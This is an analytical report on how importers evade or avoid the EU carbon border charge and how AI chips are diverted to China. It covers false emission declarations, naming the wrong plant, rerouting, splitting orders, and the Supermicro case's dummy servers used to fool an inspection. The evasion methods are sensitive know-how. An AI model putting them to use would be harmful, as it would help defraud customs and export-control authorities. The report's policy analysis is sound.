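CN codes are a poor guide to emissions because governments designed them for charging customs duty. Two grades of cement that are charged the same duty can share a code even if they contain different amounts of clinker, which customs officers didn't need to know before CBAM. The Commission describes the same problem in fertilisers, whose emissions depend on their nitrogen content, and in alloy steels, whose emissions depend partly on their chromium, manganese and nickel content.

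A plant can also understate the emissions of its exports without anyone lying. Suppose it makes equal amounts of the two cements and calculates a single average of 0.68 tonnes of CO2 per tonne for the whole code. If it sends only the 95% grade to Europe, importers declare 0.68 for cement that actually emitted 0.81 and save about €10 a tonne. A verifier would find nothing wrong with the average. As long as the rules allow a plant to average across a code, this is avoidance, not evasion.

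### Naming the wrong plant

An annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* gives the example of an importer who buys 90 tonnes of a good from plant A, which emits 4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, and 10 tonnes from plant B, which emits 1 tonne. The importer declares 10 tonnes from plant A and 90 tonnes from plant B.

| | Tonnes actually bought | Tonnes declared | True CO2 | Declared CO2 |
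|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A (4 t CO2 per tonne) | 90 | 10 | 360 t | 40 t |
| Plant B (1 t CO2 per tonne) | 10 | 90 | 10 t | 90 t |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 370 t | 130 t |

The importer has hidden 240 tonnes of CO2, worth €19,200 at €80 a certificate. If both plants have the same benchmark, the importer saves the full amount from the first year.

A verifier can inspect both plants correctly and still miss the swap. The verifier visits plant B, checks its fuel records and meters, and correctly certifies that it emits 1 tonne of CO2 per tonne of product. Months later, in Europe, the importer decides how many tonnes to declare at that figure. The verifier's report does not show how much each customer bought, and customs records show that 100 tonnes arrived but not which plant made them. The importer also declares 100 tonnes in total, so comparing the declaration with customs records reveals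 no discrepancy.

If the European Commission knew plant B's annual output, it could catch the crudest cases by adding up everything that importers attributed to the plant and checking whether the total exceeded that output. The Commission has proposed that foreign plants must register before importers can use their actual values, which would make this easier. But a large, clean plant that sells mostly to local customers could let importers attribute a lot of other companies' steel to it before the total exceeded its output.

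The same false claim is harder to sustain when the importer and the two plants have no ties to one another. Plant B has to make its verified figures available, and its managers may object if an importer uses them for a rival's goods. The claim is easier to sustain for a trading company that buys from both plants, or for a manufacturer that owns both plants and a European importer.

### What the evidence shows so far

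The Commission examined the actual values that importers reported for cement in late 2024 and early 2025. Within the product code with the most cement declarations, they ranged from 0.16 to 1.27 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. Even at the plant with the most data, values within that code ranged from 0.37 to 1.05, almost a threefold difference.

These figures show how much room there is for false declarations, but not that anyone made one. A value of 0.16 is plausible for cement that is mostly slag. Values above about 0.85 are harder to explain by clinker content, since even pure clinker does not exceed that in the illustration above. They might come from inefficient kilns, the plant's electricity, unusual products or mistakes. Declarations did not need to be verified during the reporting period, and the Commission removed outliers before calculating the range, so the true spread could be wider or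 narrower.

A false declaration can escape notice if it falls within the range that officials regard as normal. If honest figures for a customs code ran from 0.80 to 0.85, an importer could hide very little. When honest figures from a single plant range from 0.37 to 1.05, an official has no reason to question a declaration of 0.55.

The Commission also surveyed customs services and the national authorities that administer CBAM. Respondents scored each listed risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, and the Commission multiplied the two scores and added up the results across respondents. It concluded that existing powers could deal with wrong product codes, understated quantities and importers who file nothing, but not with false emission intensities. This makes sense, because customs officers can weigh or inspect a cargo and have long caught false codes. The scores reflect what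 officials worry about, since there was no charge to evade before 2026 and so they had no cases to count.

Industry had similar worries. In a public consultation in the summer of 2025, the Commission identified 142 respondents who produced or traded the basic goods that CBAM covers, or represented companies that did. Of these, 111 agreed that circumvention could make CBAM less effective. The Commission asked those 111 about five possible causes.

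| Possible cause | Respondents who called it relevant or very relevant |
|---|---|
| False emission intensity | 87% |
| False production details | 85% |
| False origin | 67% |
| Wrong CN code | 50% |
| No declaration at all | 43% |

Many of the respondents had an interest in the answer. About four-fifths of those who answered the wider consultation, excluding an organised campaign, were based in the EU, where producers gain if imports face stricter checks. In a December 2024 paper, the cement industry warned the Commission about falsely declared clinker content. The registry data later confirmed that emissions vary as much as the industry had said, but could not confirm that importers would exploit that variation.

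The respondents agreed less about what to do. Of the 103 who thought variation within a code created a risk, 47% expected more detailed information in the registry to help, and 43% expected finer customs codes to help.

### How default values encourage disclosure

The mark-up on default values gives cleaner plants a reason to hire a verifier. The Commission's rules set the mark-up for most goods at 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028, but at 1% for fertilisers.

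Suppose a country has five plants of equal size that emit between 0.5 and 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product, with an average of 0.7. The table shows the emissions on which importers would pay if every plant reported honestly and used the lower of its actual value and the default. It ignores free allocation and the cost of verification.

| Plant's true emissions | Default 0.77 (10% mark-up) | Default 0.91 (30% mark-up) | Default 0.60 (set too low) |
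|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

With a 10% mark-up, the three cleanest plants disclose their emissions and the other two use the default. With a 30% mark-up, even the dirtiest plant saves money by disclosing, but only €0.80 per tonne of product, so it will disclose only if it exports enough for the savings to cover the verifier's fee.

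In theory, a regulator could get the same result with a smaller mark-up by treating a plant's failure to disclose as evidence of high emissions. Once the three cleaner plants had disclosed, the regulator would know that the other two were dirtier than average and could raise the default to their average of 0.85 plus 10%. Both would then disclose too. CBAM instead bases its defaults on the average for the whole country.

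The last column shows what happens when the default is too low. The three dirtiest plants don't report their actual emissions, so the default applies, and importers pay for 17% less CO2 than the five plants released, although no declaration is false. The Commission could set the default too low if its data on a country came mainly from the more modern plants, or because emissions vary within a code. If the average for a cement code is 0.68 and the mark-up is 10%, the default is about 0.75, which is still below the 0.81 for the 95% grade. An importer of that grade would pay less by using the default than by declaring actual emissions.

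The Commission proposed to waive the mark-up for some manufactured goods that will enter CBAM in 2028, if they combine materials from several sectors. Their makers would struggle to collect verified figures from every supplier, so the mark-up would penalize honest companies for missing data they could not obtain. But without a mark-up, any maker whose materials are dirtier than average does better by using the default. EUbusiness reports that the 2028 extension should raise the annual value of imports under CBAM from €111 billion to €265 billion, though the waiver would apply to only some of the added imports.

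A high default gives plants a reason to report their own emissions, so CBAM depends more on verifiers to catch false figures. If the default is 0.77, the dirtiest plant in the example, which emits 0.9, can use the default and needs no verifier. If the default is 0.91, reporting the true figure saves the plant almost nothing, while falsely reporting 0.6 saves it about €25 a tonne.

### Who pays the verifier?

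A plant normally chooses and pays its own verifier, under both CBAM and the EU's emissions trading system. A verifier who reports high emissions may lose the client to one who reports lower figures.

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measured plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. The researchers left about half the plants under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

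Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to underreport it.

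The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of the random assignment from the effects of the fees and the repeat measurements. The plants also had a different incentive from those under CBAM. A plant in Gujarat needed a reading below a fixed limit, so false readings showed up as a cluster just under it. CBAM charges for every tonne, so a plant gains from any understatement, and false figures need not cluster around any value.

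Competition between verifiers may make them more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages test their own customers' cars. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The study was observational, but the pattern is consistent with customers shopping around for leniency. The EU needs many more accredited verifiers to keep CBAM running, but adding them also gives plants more choice.

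National accreditation bodies can withdraw a CBAM verifier's accreditation, and the Commission has proposed common verification procedures to make verifiers easier for these bodies to monitor. Gujarat's experience suggests that repeating some of the measurements would work better, but there the regulator had authority over the plants. The EU cannot send technicians into a steelworks in another country without permission. If it assigned verifiers to foreign plants while letting European plants choose their own, exporting countries could also complain of discrimination.

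### Finer codes and composition tests

The Commission intends to address the first gap by subdividing the CN codes, adding digits that specify the clinker content of cement, the nitrogen content of fertilisers and the alloy content of steel. Plants would then calculate emissions separately for each category, which would end most of the averaging across grades. Importers would have to state the composition in the customs declaration when the goods arrive, as well as in the CBAM declaration they file the following year. Customs officers could then pick out large consignments of supposedly low-emission goods and examine them while they were still in port.

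Some averaging would remain within each category. If one category covered cement with 65% to 79% clinker, emissions at the two ends would differ by about 0.12 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement, or €9.50 at €80 a certificate. That is a little under half the gap between the 65% and 95% grades. Narrower categories would reduce the difference further, but plants would have to calculate more figures.

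The importer declares the new code, so its value depends on whether anyone tests the goods. X-ray analysis identifies the minerals in clinker, chemists routinely measure nitrogen in fertiliser, and a handheld instrument can measure the chromium and nickel in a steel bar within seconds. Most cement sold for construction in the EU also carries a standard type that tells builders roughly how much clinker it contains, because this affects how quickly the concrete gains strength. An importer who declared 95% clinker cement as 65% to the CBAM authority would still have to sell it to builders as the 95% grade, and an official could compare the declaration with the grade.

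Composition tests reveal much less about how a plant made the goods. Two identical bags of cement may come from an efficient kiln and a wasteful one. Traces of copper and tin suggest that steel came from scrap, but they don't measure the emissions from making it. Tests therefore work best against lies about a good's grade and hardly help to detect lies about the plant that made it.

Countries will also differ in how much they test. Customs authorities interviewed for the Commission expected to spend from about €14,000 to €1.8 million a year on border checks, inspections and enforcement for CBAM. They made these estimates before the charge began, and their countries import very different amounts. But €14,000 would not pay for much laboratory work, and an importer can choose a port in a country that tests less.

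### Proof of where and when

The Commission proposed closing the second gap by letting itself and the national authorities demand evidence that goods came from the declared plant and production period. For goods with widely varying emissions, importers would have to file this evidence with every declaration. The period matters because a plant's emissions change over time. If a steelworks replaces a blast furnace with an electric furnace in mid-2027, its later figures should not apply to steel it made before the change.

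For steel, the most suitable evidence is the mill certificate, in which the steelworks describes a batch of metal and usually states where and when it was made. EU importers already use these certificates to show that their steel contains no Russian iron, which the EU has banned. Officials therefore know how to read them, and the Commission expects the extra cost to be negligible. The Commission would accept other documents, such as invoices, where no certificate exists.

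In the two-plant example, the importer would need certificates from plant B for 90 tonnes of goods when plant B had supplied only 10. The importer would have to forge them or find someone at plant B to issue false ones. Either is riskier than typing a different number into a declaration and leaves a document that investigators can check with the plant. The rule is weaker where one company owns both plants, because the same managers control both sets of certificates. It is also weaker for goods like cement, which traders may mix in silos, so that a cargo has no single plant of origin.

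The Commission considered demanding proof for all goods whose importers use actual values, but rejected this as a disproportionate burden. Its targeted version is less burdensome, but the Commission must predict where importers will cheat before it has seen any annual declarations. The Council of the EU kept the targeted version in its June 2026 position. Summaries of the December deal include a promise of better traceability but no list of the documents required.

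Even if the final law includes all of this, the new checks will arrive late. The Commission's proposal postponed until January 2028 the changes that need new functions in the CBAM registry, and the finer codes need separate implementing rules. Importers will probably declare their 2026 goods, and perhaps 2027 goods, under the old codes and without routine proof of which plant made them.

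## How are goods rerouted or altered to escape the carbon charge?

Besides declaring false emissions figures, importers can escape the charge by changing the goods or how they import them. They can send steel through another country, have it processed until it falls under a customs code that isn't charged, divide it among many small importers, or buy metal made from factory offcuts. CBAM is too new for anyone to know how often this happens. But companies have rerouted and altered metal goods for decades to escape anti-dumping duties, and investigators have documented many cases.

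### Claiming another country of origin

Suppose the default value for a steel product is 2.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne in country A and 1.6 in country B. An importer buys steel made in A, ships it through a port in B and declares B as its origin. This is evasion because the declaration is false. At €80 a certificate, it saves €64 per tonne of steel, or €1.28 million on a 20,000-tonne shipload.

Under EU customs law, goods made entirely in one country originate there. Goods made in several countries originate in the last one where a company did substantial, economically justified processing that created a new product or was an important stage of manufacture. Rolling a thick steel slab into thin coil can meet this test, but unloading and relabelling do not.

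The importer can therefore get the same €64 honestly. If a mill in B buys slabs from A's blast furnaces and rolls them into coil, the coil originates in B. If the importer then uses B's default value, the charge is based on B's average emissions, even though furnaces in A released most of the CO2. This arrangement is avoidance unless a specific rule forbids it.

Neither version helps an importer who declares an accurate actual value, because that figure includes all the emissions from making the steel, whichever route it took. The true plant therefore matters more to CBAM than the country. An official who knows the plant also knows the country, but the country alone may not show whether the steel came from an electric furnace or a blast furnace. In the earlier steel example, that difference was worth €120 a tonne, almost twice the gap between the two countries' defaults.

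Origin matters most when a country is exempt. CBAM does not apply to goods from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland, which belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it. The EU also plans to exempt British goods from January 2028, once it has passed the legislation (Silva, 2026, *Free allocation alignment underpins UK-EU mutual CBAM accord*). A false claim of British origin would then remove the whole charge. For blast-furnace steel that emits 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, the charge avoided would be about €59 a tonne in 2028 and €160 in 2034.

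For some products, the Council of the EU wanted importers to prove where the metal was first made in liquid form and cast into a solid. Steelmakers call this the "melt and pour" location. It stays the same however many countries later roll, coat or cut the steel, so this proof would show that the slabs came from country A. The requirement would not help with cement or fertiliser.

### How investigators proved rerouting in anti-dumping cases

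An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on imports sold at unfairly low prices. It usually applies to one product from one country, which gives sellers a reason to ship the product through another country.

To extend a duty to a second country, the European Commission must show that the pattern of trade changed without sufficient economic reason other than the duty. It also needs evidence that the new imports are undermining the duty and are still being dumped. If a factory in the second country only assembles or finishes the goods, the Commission can act when at least 60% of the value of the parts comes from the country under the duty, unless the work adds more than 25% to the manufacturing cost.

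The EU imposed duties of up to 85% on Chinese steel screws and bolts in January 2009. Imports from Malaysia then grew, and in October 2010 the Commission opened an investigation. It compared trade flows and asked Malaysian companies where they got their goods. In July 2011 the EU extended the 85% duty to screws and bolts sent from Malaysia, but exempted nine manufacturers that it judged genuine. Customs offices had registered imports from the start of the investigation, so the EU could collect the duty on those that had arrived since then. The investigation took about nine months, but rerouted goods had been able to enter without the duty for some 21 months before it began.

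Something similar happened with cold-rolled steel in the United States. After the country put duties on the Chinese product, annual shipments from Vietnam rose from $9 million to $215 million, according to the Commerce Department. After an inquiry of about 18 months, the department found that Vietnamese mills were processing Chinese steel, and in May 2018 it extended the duties to their output. The Vietnamese mills had done real work on the steel, so this case was closer to the rolling mill in country B than to a false label.

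Liu and Shi (2019), in *Anti-dumping Duty Circumvention through Trade Rerouting*, looked for the same pattern across many Chinese products subject to US duties. They found that China's exports of these products to third countries became more closely correlated with US imports of them from those countries. Rerouting would produce this correlation, but a correlation cannot show that any particular shipment was Chinese.

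Estimates of rerouting depend heavily on the method. *Exports in Disguise?* (Iyoha, Malesky, Wen and colleagues, 2024) examined Vietnam's trade during the US-China tariff war. Rerouting appeared to make up about 16% of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2021 when the study counted every product that Vietnam both bought from China and sold to the United States, but only about 2% when it counted cases in which the same company did both. The higher figure includes goods made in Vietnam that China also sells, while the lower one misses goods that pass from one company to another on the way.

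CBAM gives traders a weaker incentive to reroute goods than most of these duties did. If steel sells for €650 a tonne, the €64 saving in the example is about 10% of the price, while the duty on Chinese screws was as high as 85%. Freight and a middleman's fee could take up much of the 10% saving. An anti-dumping duty also depends on the country of origin, whereas CBAM depends on it mainly when the importer uses a default value. The anti-dumping cases are therefore a better guide to how slowly governments respond than to how much carbon-charged steel will be rerouted.

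### Processing a good until it leaves the list

CBAM applies to listed customs codes, so a small change to a product can move it to a code that isn't listed. Exporters have used this method to avoid anti-dumping duties. In 2009 the EU put a duty on Chinese household aluminium foil between 0.008 and 0.018 millimetres thick, in rolls no wider than 650 millimetres. Companies began to import foil that was slightly thinner or came in wider rolls, which they could cut to size in Europe. The EU did not extend the duty to these products until February 2017, and it exempted foil intended for other uses. In September 2021 it also extended the duties to Chinese foil arriving through Thailand.

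CBAM already has a rule against minor changes that take goods outside its list, according to ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Vote to Expand List of Products Under CBAM*. Under the 2023 regulation, slightly modifying a good in this way is circumvention unless the change alters its essential characteristics. The Commission can add the modified product to the list, but only after it has found an established pattern, so, as with the foil, trade must shift before it can act.

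Some old methods of avoiding duties will not work against CBAM. A Chinese mill once added a trace of boron to steel plate, which made it "alloy steel" for customs purposes. The US Commerce Department ruled in 2009 that this was circumvention. CBAM covers both ordinary and alloy steel, so adding boron would not remove the charge.

More thorough processing is harder to stop. A steel spring is clearly a different product from the wire used to make it, and an importer who buys springs instead of wire breaks no rule. The European Commission accepts that companies can legally avoid the charge by importing slightly altered goods further down the production chain.

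Moving work abroad to avoid the charge is worthwhile only if the added cost is less than the charge. Suppose a European company buys steel sheet with emissions of 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne and bends it into brackets that CBAM does not cover. If having the brackets made abroad costs an extra €60 per tonne of steel, mostly because they take up more space on a ship than flat sheet, the move would lose money in 2026, when the charge on the sheet is about €51, but save money by 2029, when the charge is €73. The company might also move the work only because its European plant has become uncompetitive, and not to avoid CBAM, but the emissions move abroad in either case.

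#### The 417 additional goods

The EU's main remedy is to extend the charge to more of these products. The December 2026 deal adds 417 product codes from January 2028. The Commission had proposed about 180, the Council wanted around 200 more, and Parliament asked for 457, according to *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* (Silva, 2026). On average, the added goods are almost 80% steel and aluminium.

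The negotiators chose products that meet three conditions. Carbon costs must be at least 5% of the product's total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and making the product must release at least 150,000 tonnes of CO2. In the Council's June version, the charge would cover only the emissions in the materials, not those from cutting, welding or assembling them. The bracket maker's customers would then pay roughly the same carbon charge on a tonne of steel whether it arrived as sheet or as brackets.

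The European Commission counted more than 2,400 product codes for goods containing materials covered by CBAM, so about 2,000 will remain uncharged after the extension. A company could still avoid the charge by making its brackets into part of a larger product that isn't on the list. Each further stage of manufacturing makes this less attractive, because labour, design and other parts account for more of the price and carbon for less. Few manufacturers would move a factory to save 1% of their costs. The 5% condition is therefore a sensible cutoff, as long as carbon prices don't rise much.

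The import condition is harder to defend as a guard against avoidance. A product that faces little foreign competition today stays off the list, so companies can switch to it to avoid the charge. Imports would then have to reach a tenth of the market before the product met the condition, and lawmakers would still have to amend the list.

The Commission's 2025 modelling suggests that the extension is still worthwhile. Without it, carbon leakage among manufacturers that use CBAM materials could be more than twice as large. That estimate was for the Commission's shorter list.

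Manufacturers disagree about how long the list should be. EUROFER, the steelmakers' association, complained that the Council's version left out many steel-intensive goods, according to SteelOrbis' *EU strengthens CBAM with broader product coverage and stricter compliance rules*. Carmakers and makers of farm machinery wanted a gradual phase-in, Silva reports, warning that importers without verified data from every supplier would have to use default values, which may exceed the real emissions. Both complaints can be right, because a steelmaker loses a customer when bracket-making moves abroad, while a carmaker who imports brackets pays a new charge on them.

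### Staying under 50 tonnes

The EU's 50-tonne exemption is meant for small importers, such as a workshop that brings in 40 tonnes of steel a year. EU rules treat artificial splitting as circumvention, so a trader breaks them by dividing one large order among several companies set up for the purpose.

The gain from each extra company is small. On 50 tonnes of steel with emissions of 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, the charge is €2,540 in 2026 and €8,000 in 2034. To bring in 10,000 tonnes without paying it, a trader would need 200 importers, each with its own registration, accounts and customs papers. Some of the benefit comes from avoiding a declarant's paperwork.

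The incentive is strongest just above the limit. An importer that exceeds 50 tonnes owes the charge on everything it imported that year, so in 2026 the first tonne over the limit adds about €2,590 to its bill instead of €51. A company that has already imported 50 tonnes has a reason to place its next order through a relative's firm.

The EU set the 50-tonne threshold so that CBAM would still cover 99% of emissions, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*. That percentage reflects how companies imported before the threshold gave them a reason to keep their imports small. The Council of the EU wanted the Commission's 2027 review to include the new manufactured goods. Many of these are lighter and more valuable than raw steel, so 50 tonnes of them is worth more. If household appliances weigh 70 kilograms each, a company could import about 700 a year without paying the carbon charge.

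The Council also wanted applicants for authorised status to name the people who control them, which would help officials spot links between large importers. But companies that stay under 50 tonnes never have to apply, so officials looking for an order split among them will have to search customs and company records for connections.

If a foreign website sells steel shelving directly to households and each buyer counts as the importer, no buyer will come near the 50-tonne threshold. EUROMETAL's *European Parliament committee backs downstream CBAM expansion and Temporary Decarbonization Fund* reports that Parliament's environment committee proposed in July 2026 to count all shipments from the same seller together. Sellers who had deliberately split shipments would owe the charge retroactively. Collecting it from a seller with no office or assets in Europe could be difficult.

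### Metal made from scrap

CBAM counts the emissions of an input only if that input is on its list of covered goods. Scrap is not on the list, so factory offcuts and scrap from old products are both rated as zero-emission. This has some logic, because most manufacturing scrap comes from factories that do not have to pay under the EU's own carbon market. But it ignores the carbon price already included in the cost of the metal in European offcuts.

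A foreign factory might make aluminium window frames half from newly smelted metal and half from offcuts. If smelting releases 2.0 tonnes of direct CO2 per tonne of metal, and emissions from remelting are ignored, each tonne of frames carries 1.0 tonne of CO2 under the original rules. Counting the offcuts at the same rate as the new metal would raise this to 2.0 tonnes and add €80 per tonne of frames to the charge, before any free allocation. Using offcuts to reduce the charge is lawful, but declaring new metal as scrap is evasion.

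The zero rating for scrap may lead people to collect metal from old cars and cans that would otherwise go to waste. Factories would keep their aluminium offcuts out of the waste even without it, because the metal is too valuable to throw away. The European Commission put the price of aluminium scrap at about €1,600 a tonne in July 2025. For offcuts, the zero rating mostly affects who buys them and where the finished goods go.

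The Council's plan would count the emissions of pre-consumer scrap (offcuts) but still treat scrap from used products as having zero emissions. Importers could be tempted to pass off offcuts as scrap from used products, since a melted offcut and a melted car door can produce identical metal. To prevent this, the Council would treat all scrap as pre-consumer unless the importer can prove otherwise.

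That puts the burden on whoever has the best access to the records, but scrap dealers mix material from many suppliers and may not have kept records. Honest recyclers with poor paperwork would pay as though they had used offcuts. According to SteelOrbis, EUROFER also objected that nobody had prepared a separate impact assessment for steel scrap. Steelmakers have some reason for concern, because scrap is the main raw material in most electric furnaces, while many aluminium products contain a large share of new metal.

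### When does a cheaper supply chain become an abuse?

Longer lists and better scrap rules work without proof of a company's motive, but the remaining proposals depend on it. The Commission's proposed rule against artificially rearranged supply chains covers arrangements that obtain a lower default value, while the Council's preamble covers changes that avoid any CBAM obligation. Parliament's environment committee wanted the existing rule on slight modification to cover slight processing too. The committee also proposed letting the Commission apply the default value of the true country of origin once it had identified a pattern of circumvention.

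In the example, a true-origin default would raise the figure from 1.6 tonnes back to 2.4 and cancel the €64 saving. This works well against steel that merely passed through a port in country B. Its effect on slabs rolled by a mill in B is less clear, because B is then the legal origin of the coil. Lawmakers could solve this by basing the default on the country where the steel was melted, but that would depart from the customs definition of origin.

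The published summaries of the December deal leave several of these points open.

| Measure | Position before the deal | Deal of 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More manufactured goods | Commission about 180 codes, Parliament 457 | 417 codes from January 2028 |
| Emissions from pre-consumer scrap | Council would count them | Not mentioned |
| Artificially arranged supply chains | Commission and Council would treat them as circumvention | Better traceability and action on evidence of abuse, with no definition given |
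| True-origin default values | Parliament's committee in favour | Not mentioned |
| One threshold per online seller | Parliament's committee in favour | Not mentioned |

Businesses object that rules based on motive will penalize ordinary decisions. Companies often move production to save money, and a carbon charge is a cost like any other. A mill in country B may buy slabs from country A because they are cheap and B has no blast furnaces. The committee tried to address this concern by limiting the rules to arrangements made "solely" to circumvent CBAM, EUROMETAL reports.

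The word "solely" would make the rule very weak, since almost any company that does real processing can cite lower wages or a nearby port as a second reason. The Council's text is stricter but inconsistent. Its preamble describes abusive practices as arrangements whose "main purpose" is an undue benefit, while its legal definition leaves out the word "main".

A dispute over motorcycles shows how a main-purpose test can work. In 2018 the EU put an extra 25% duty on American motorcycles in retaliation for US tariffs on steel and aluminium. Harley-Davidson told investors it would make its bikes for Europe outside the United States to avoid the duty, and it began supplying them from a factory in Thailand. Belgian customs accepted the bikes as Thai, but the Commission made Belgium withdraw that decision, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the Commission in November 2024. The factory was real,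 but under EU customs law processing does not change a product's origin if its main purpose is to avoid such a duty.

The case partly supports the business objection, since having a genuine factory did not protect the company. It also shows that the Commission may depend heavily on companies stating their motives in public, which they now have good reason to avoid. A numerical test like the one for anti-dumping duties would be more predictable, though a mill could add just enough work to pass it.

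CBAM gives honest companies a defence that Harley-Davidson lacked. The mill in country B can have its emissions verified, including those from making the slabs it buys. Importers can then declare and pay for the actual emissions, whatever the mill's reasons for buying the slabs. The objection is stronger for small manufacturers whose suppliers will not share their data, because they may have to use a default value.

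## How are banned chips smuggled, and how many reach China?

Chip smugglers use third countries to hide where the goods are going, whereas traders evading a duty on steel use them to hide where it came from. The chips are genuine, and the first sale often looks legal to the seller. The sale is evasion because someone involved knows that the declared buyer will forward the chips to China without a licence from BIS.

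Chips are also worth far more for their weight than steel. Federal prosecutors allege that one Californian dealer ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. At 1.5 times the price, ten of those servers would sell for about $1.4 million more than they cost. In the earlier example of a false country of origin, an importer had to ship 20,000 tonnes of steel to save €1.28 million. Freight costs therefore hardly matter to a chip smuggler, though they discourage many ways of escaping the carbon charge.

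### From the factory to the buyer

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, usually eight to a machine, and sell the servers to data-centre companies or to distributors who resell them. Smuggled chips follow the same path as other chips up to this point.

Diversion begins with a company that claims to want the servers for itself. It may be a shell with no real business in chips, as prosecutors allege of Janford Realtor in Florida, or a working company that orders far more than it can use. Until 19 November 2026, American companies could generally ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent. As a result, the seller's compliance staff were often the only people who checked the buyer's claim before the servers left.

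After delivery, a shipping firm sends the servers on to China, where a broker has usually already found a customer. Epoch AI notes that Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that are under US export controls, so dealers there can advertise them.

| Step | What Nvidia or the server builder hears | Records that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia supplies the server builder | The builder's name and, for some large orders, the planned user | Orders, chip serial numbers |
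| The builder sells to the declared buyer | The buyer will use the servers itself at a stated address | End-user statement, invoice, bank payment, server serial numbers |
| The declared buyer takes delivery | The servers are in storage or in use | Warehouse lease, customs entries, inspection reports |
| A shipping firm sends them to China | Nothing | Freight papers, messages between brokers |
| A dealer sells to the final buyer | Nothing | Contracts, advertisements, public purchasing notices |

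Different people hold these records in different countries. The server builder has the serial numbers but does not know where the machines went after delivery, and the Chinese customer has a contract for the chips but may not know which company first bought them. Investigators have to match the serial numbers to the contract, but the most useful documents are often in China, where investigators cannot search.

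### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men over what was then the largest alleged diversion of AI chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that Supermicro said it was the company.

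Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records to persuade Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user.

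Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often mistake for the value of the servers smuggled. The Justice Department gives a specific figure for only one period, alleging that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. In the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, prosecutors also allege that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that "most" of them went to China, which implies a total of more than $1.25 billion.

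Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s. If the $510 million was spent on the same mix, it bought about 16,000 chips, equivalent to about 29,000 H100s.

Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. By then, prosecutors allege, the real servers were in China and the defendants had filled a warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers can miss such fakes. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would be a much better test.

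The defendants left many records despite these precautions. Investigators obtained encrypted messages about order sizes and destinations in China, and Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). These records helped investigators reconstruct the shipments after the servers had gone.

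Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, which *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists as conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors still have to prove their case against the others.

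Liaw has pleaded not guilty. He resigned from all his positions at Supermicro the day after his arrest, according to Fortune (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that his trial was postponed from November to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. According to Constantin, the company says that it is cooperating with them and that no one now in its top management knew of the scheme.

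### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia hardware on a similar scale. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that it imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware from 2023 to November 2025, including at least 136,000 processors. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors across Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, which would be worth $1.7 billion at the average price per processor across all the imports.

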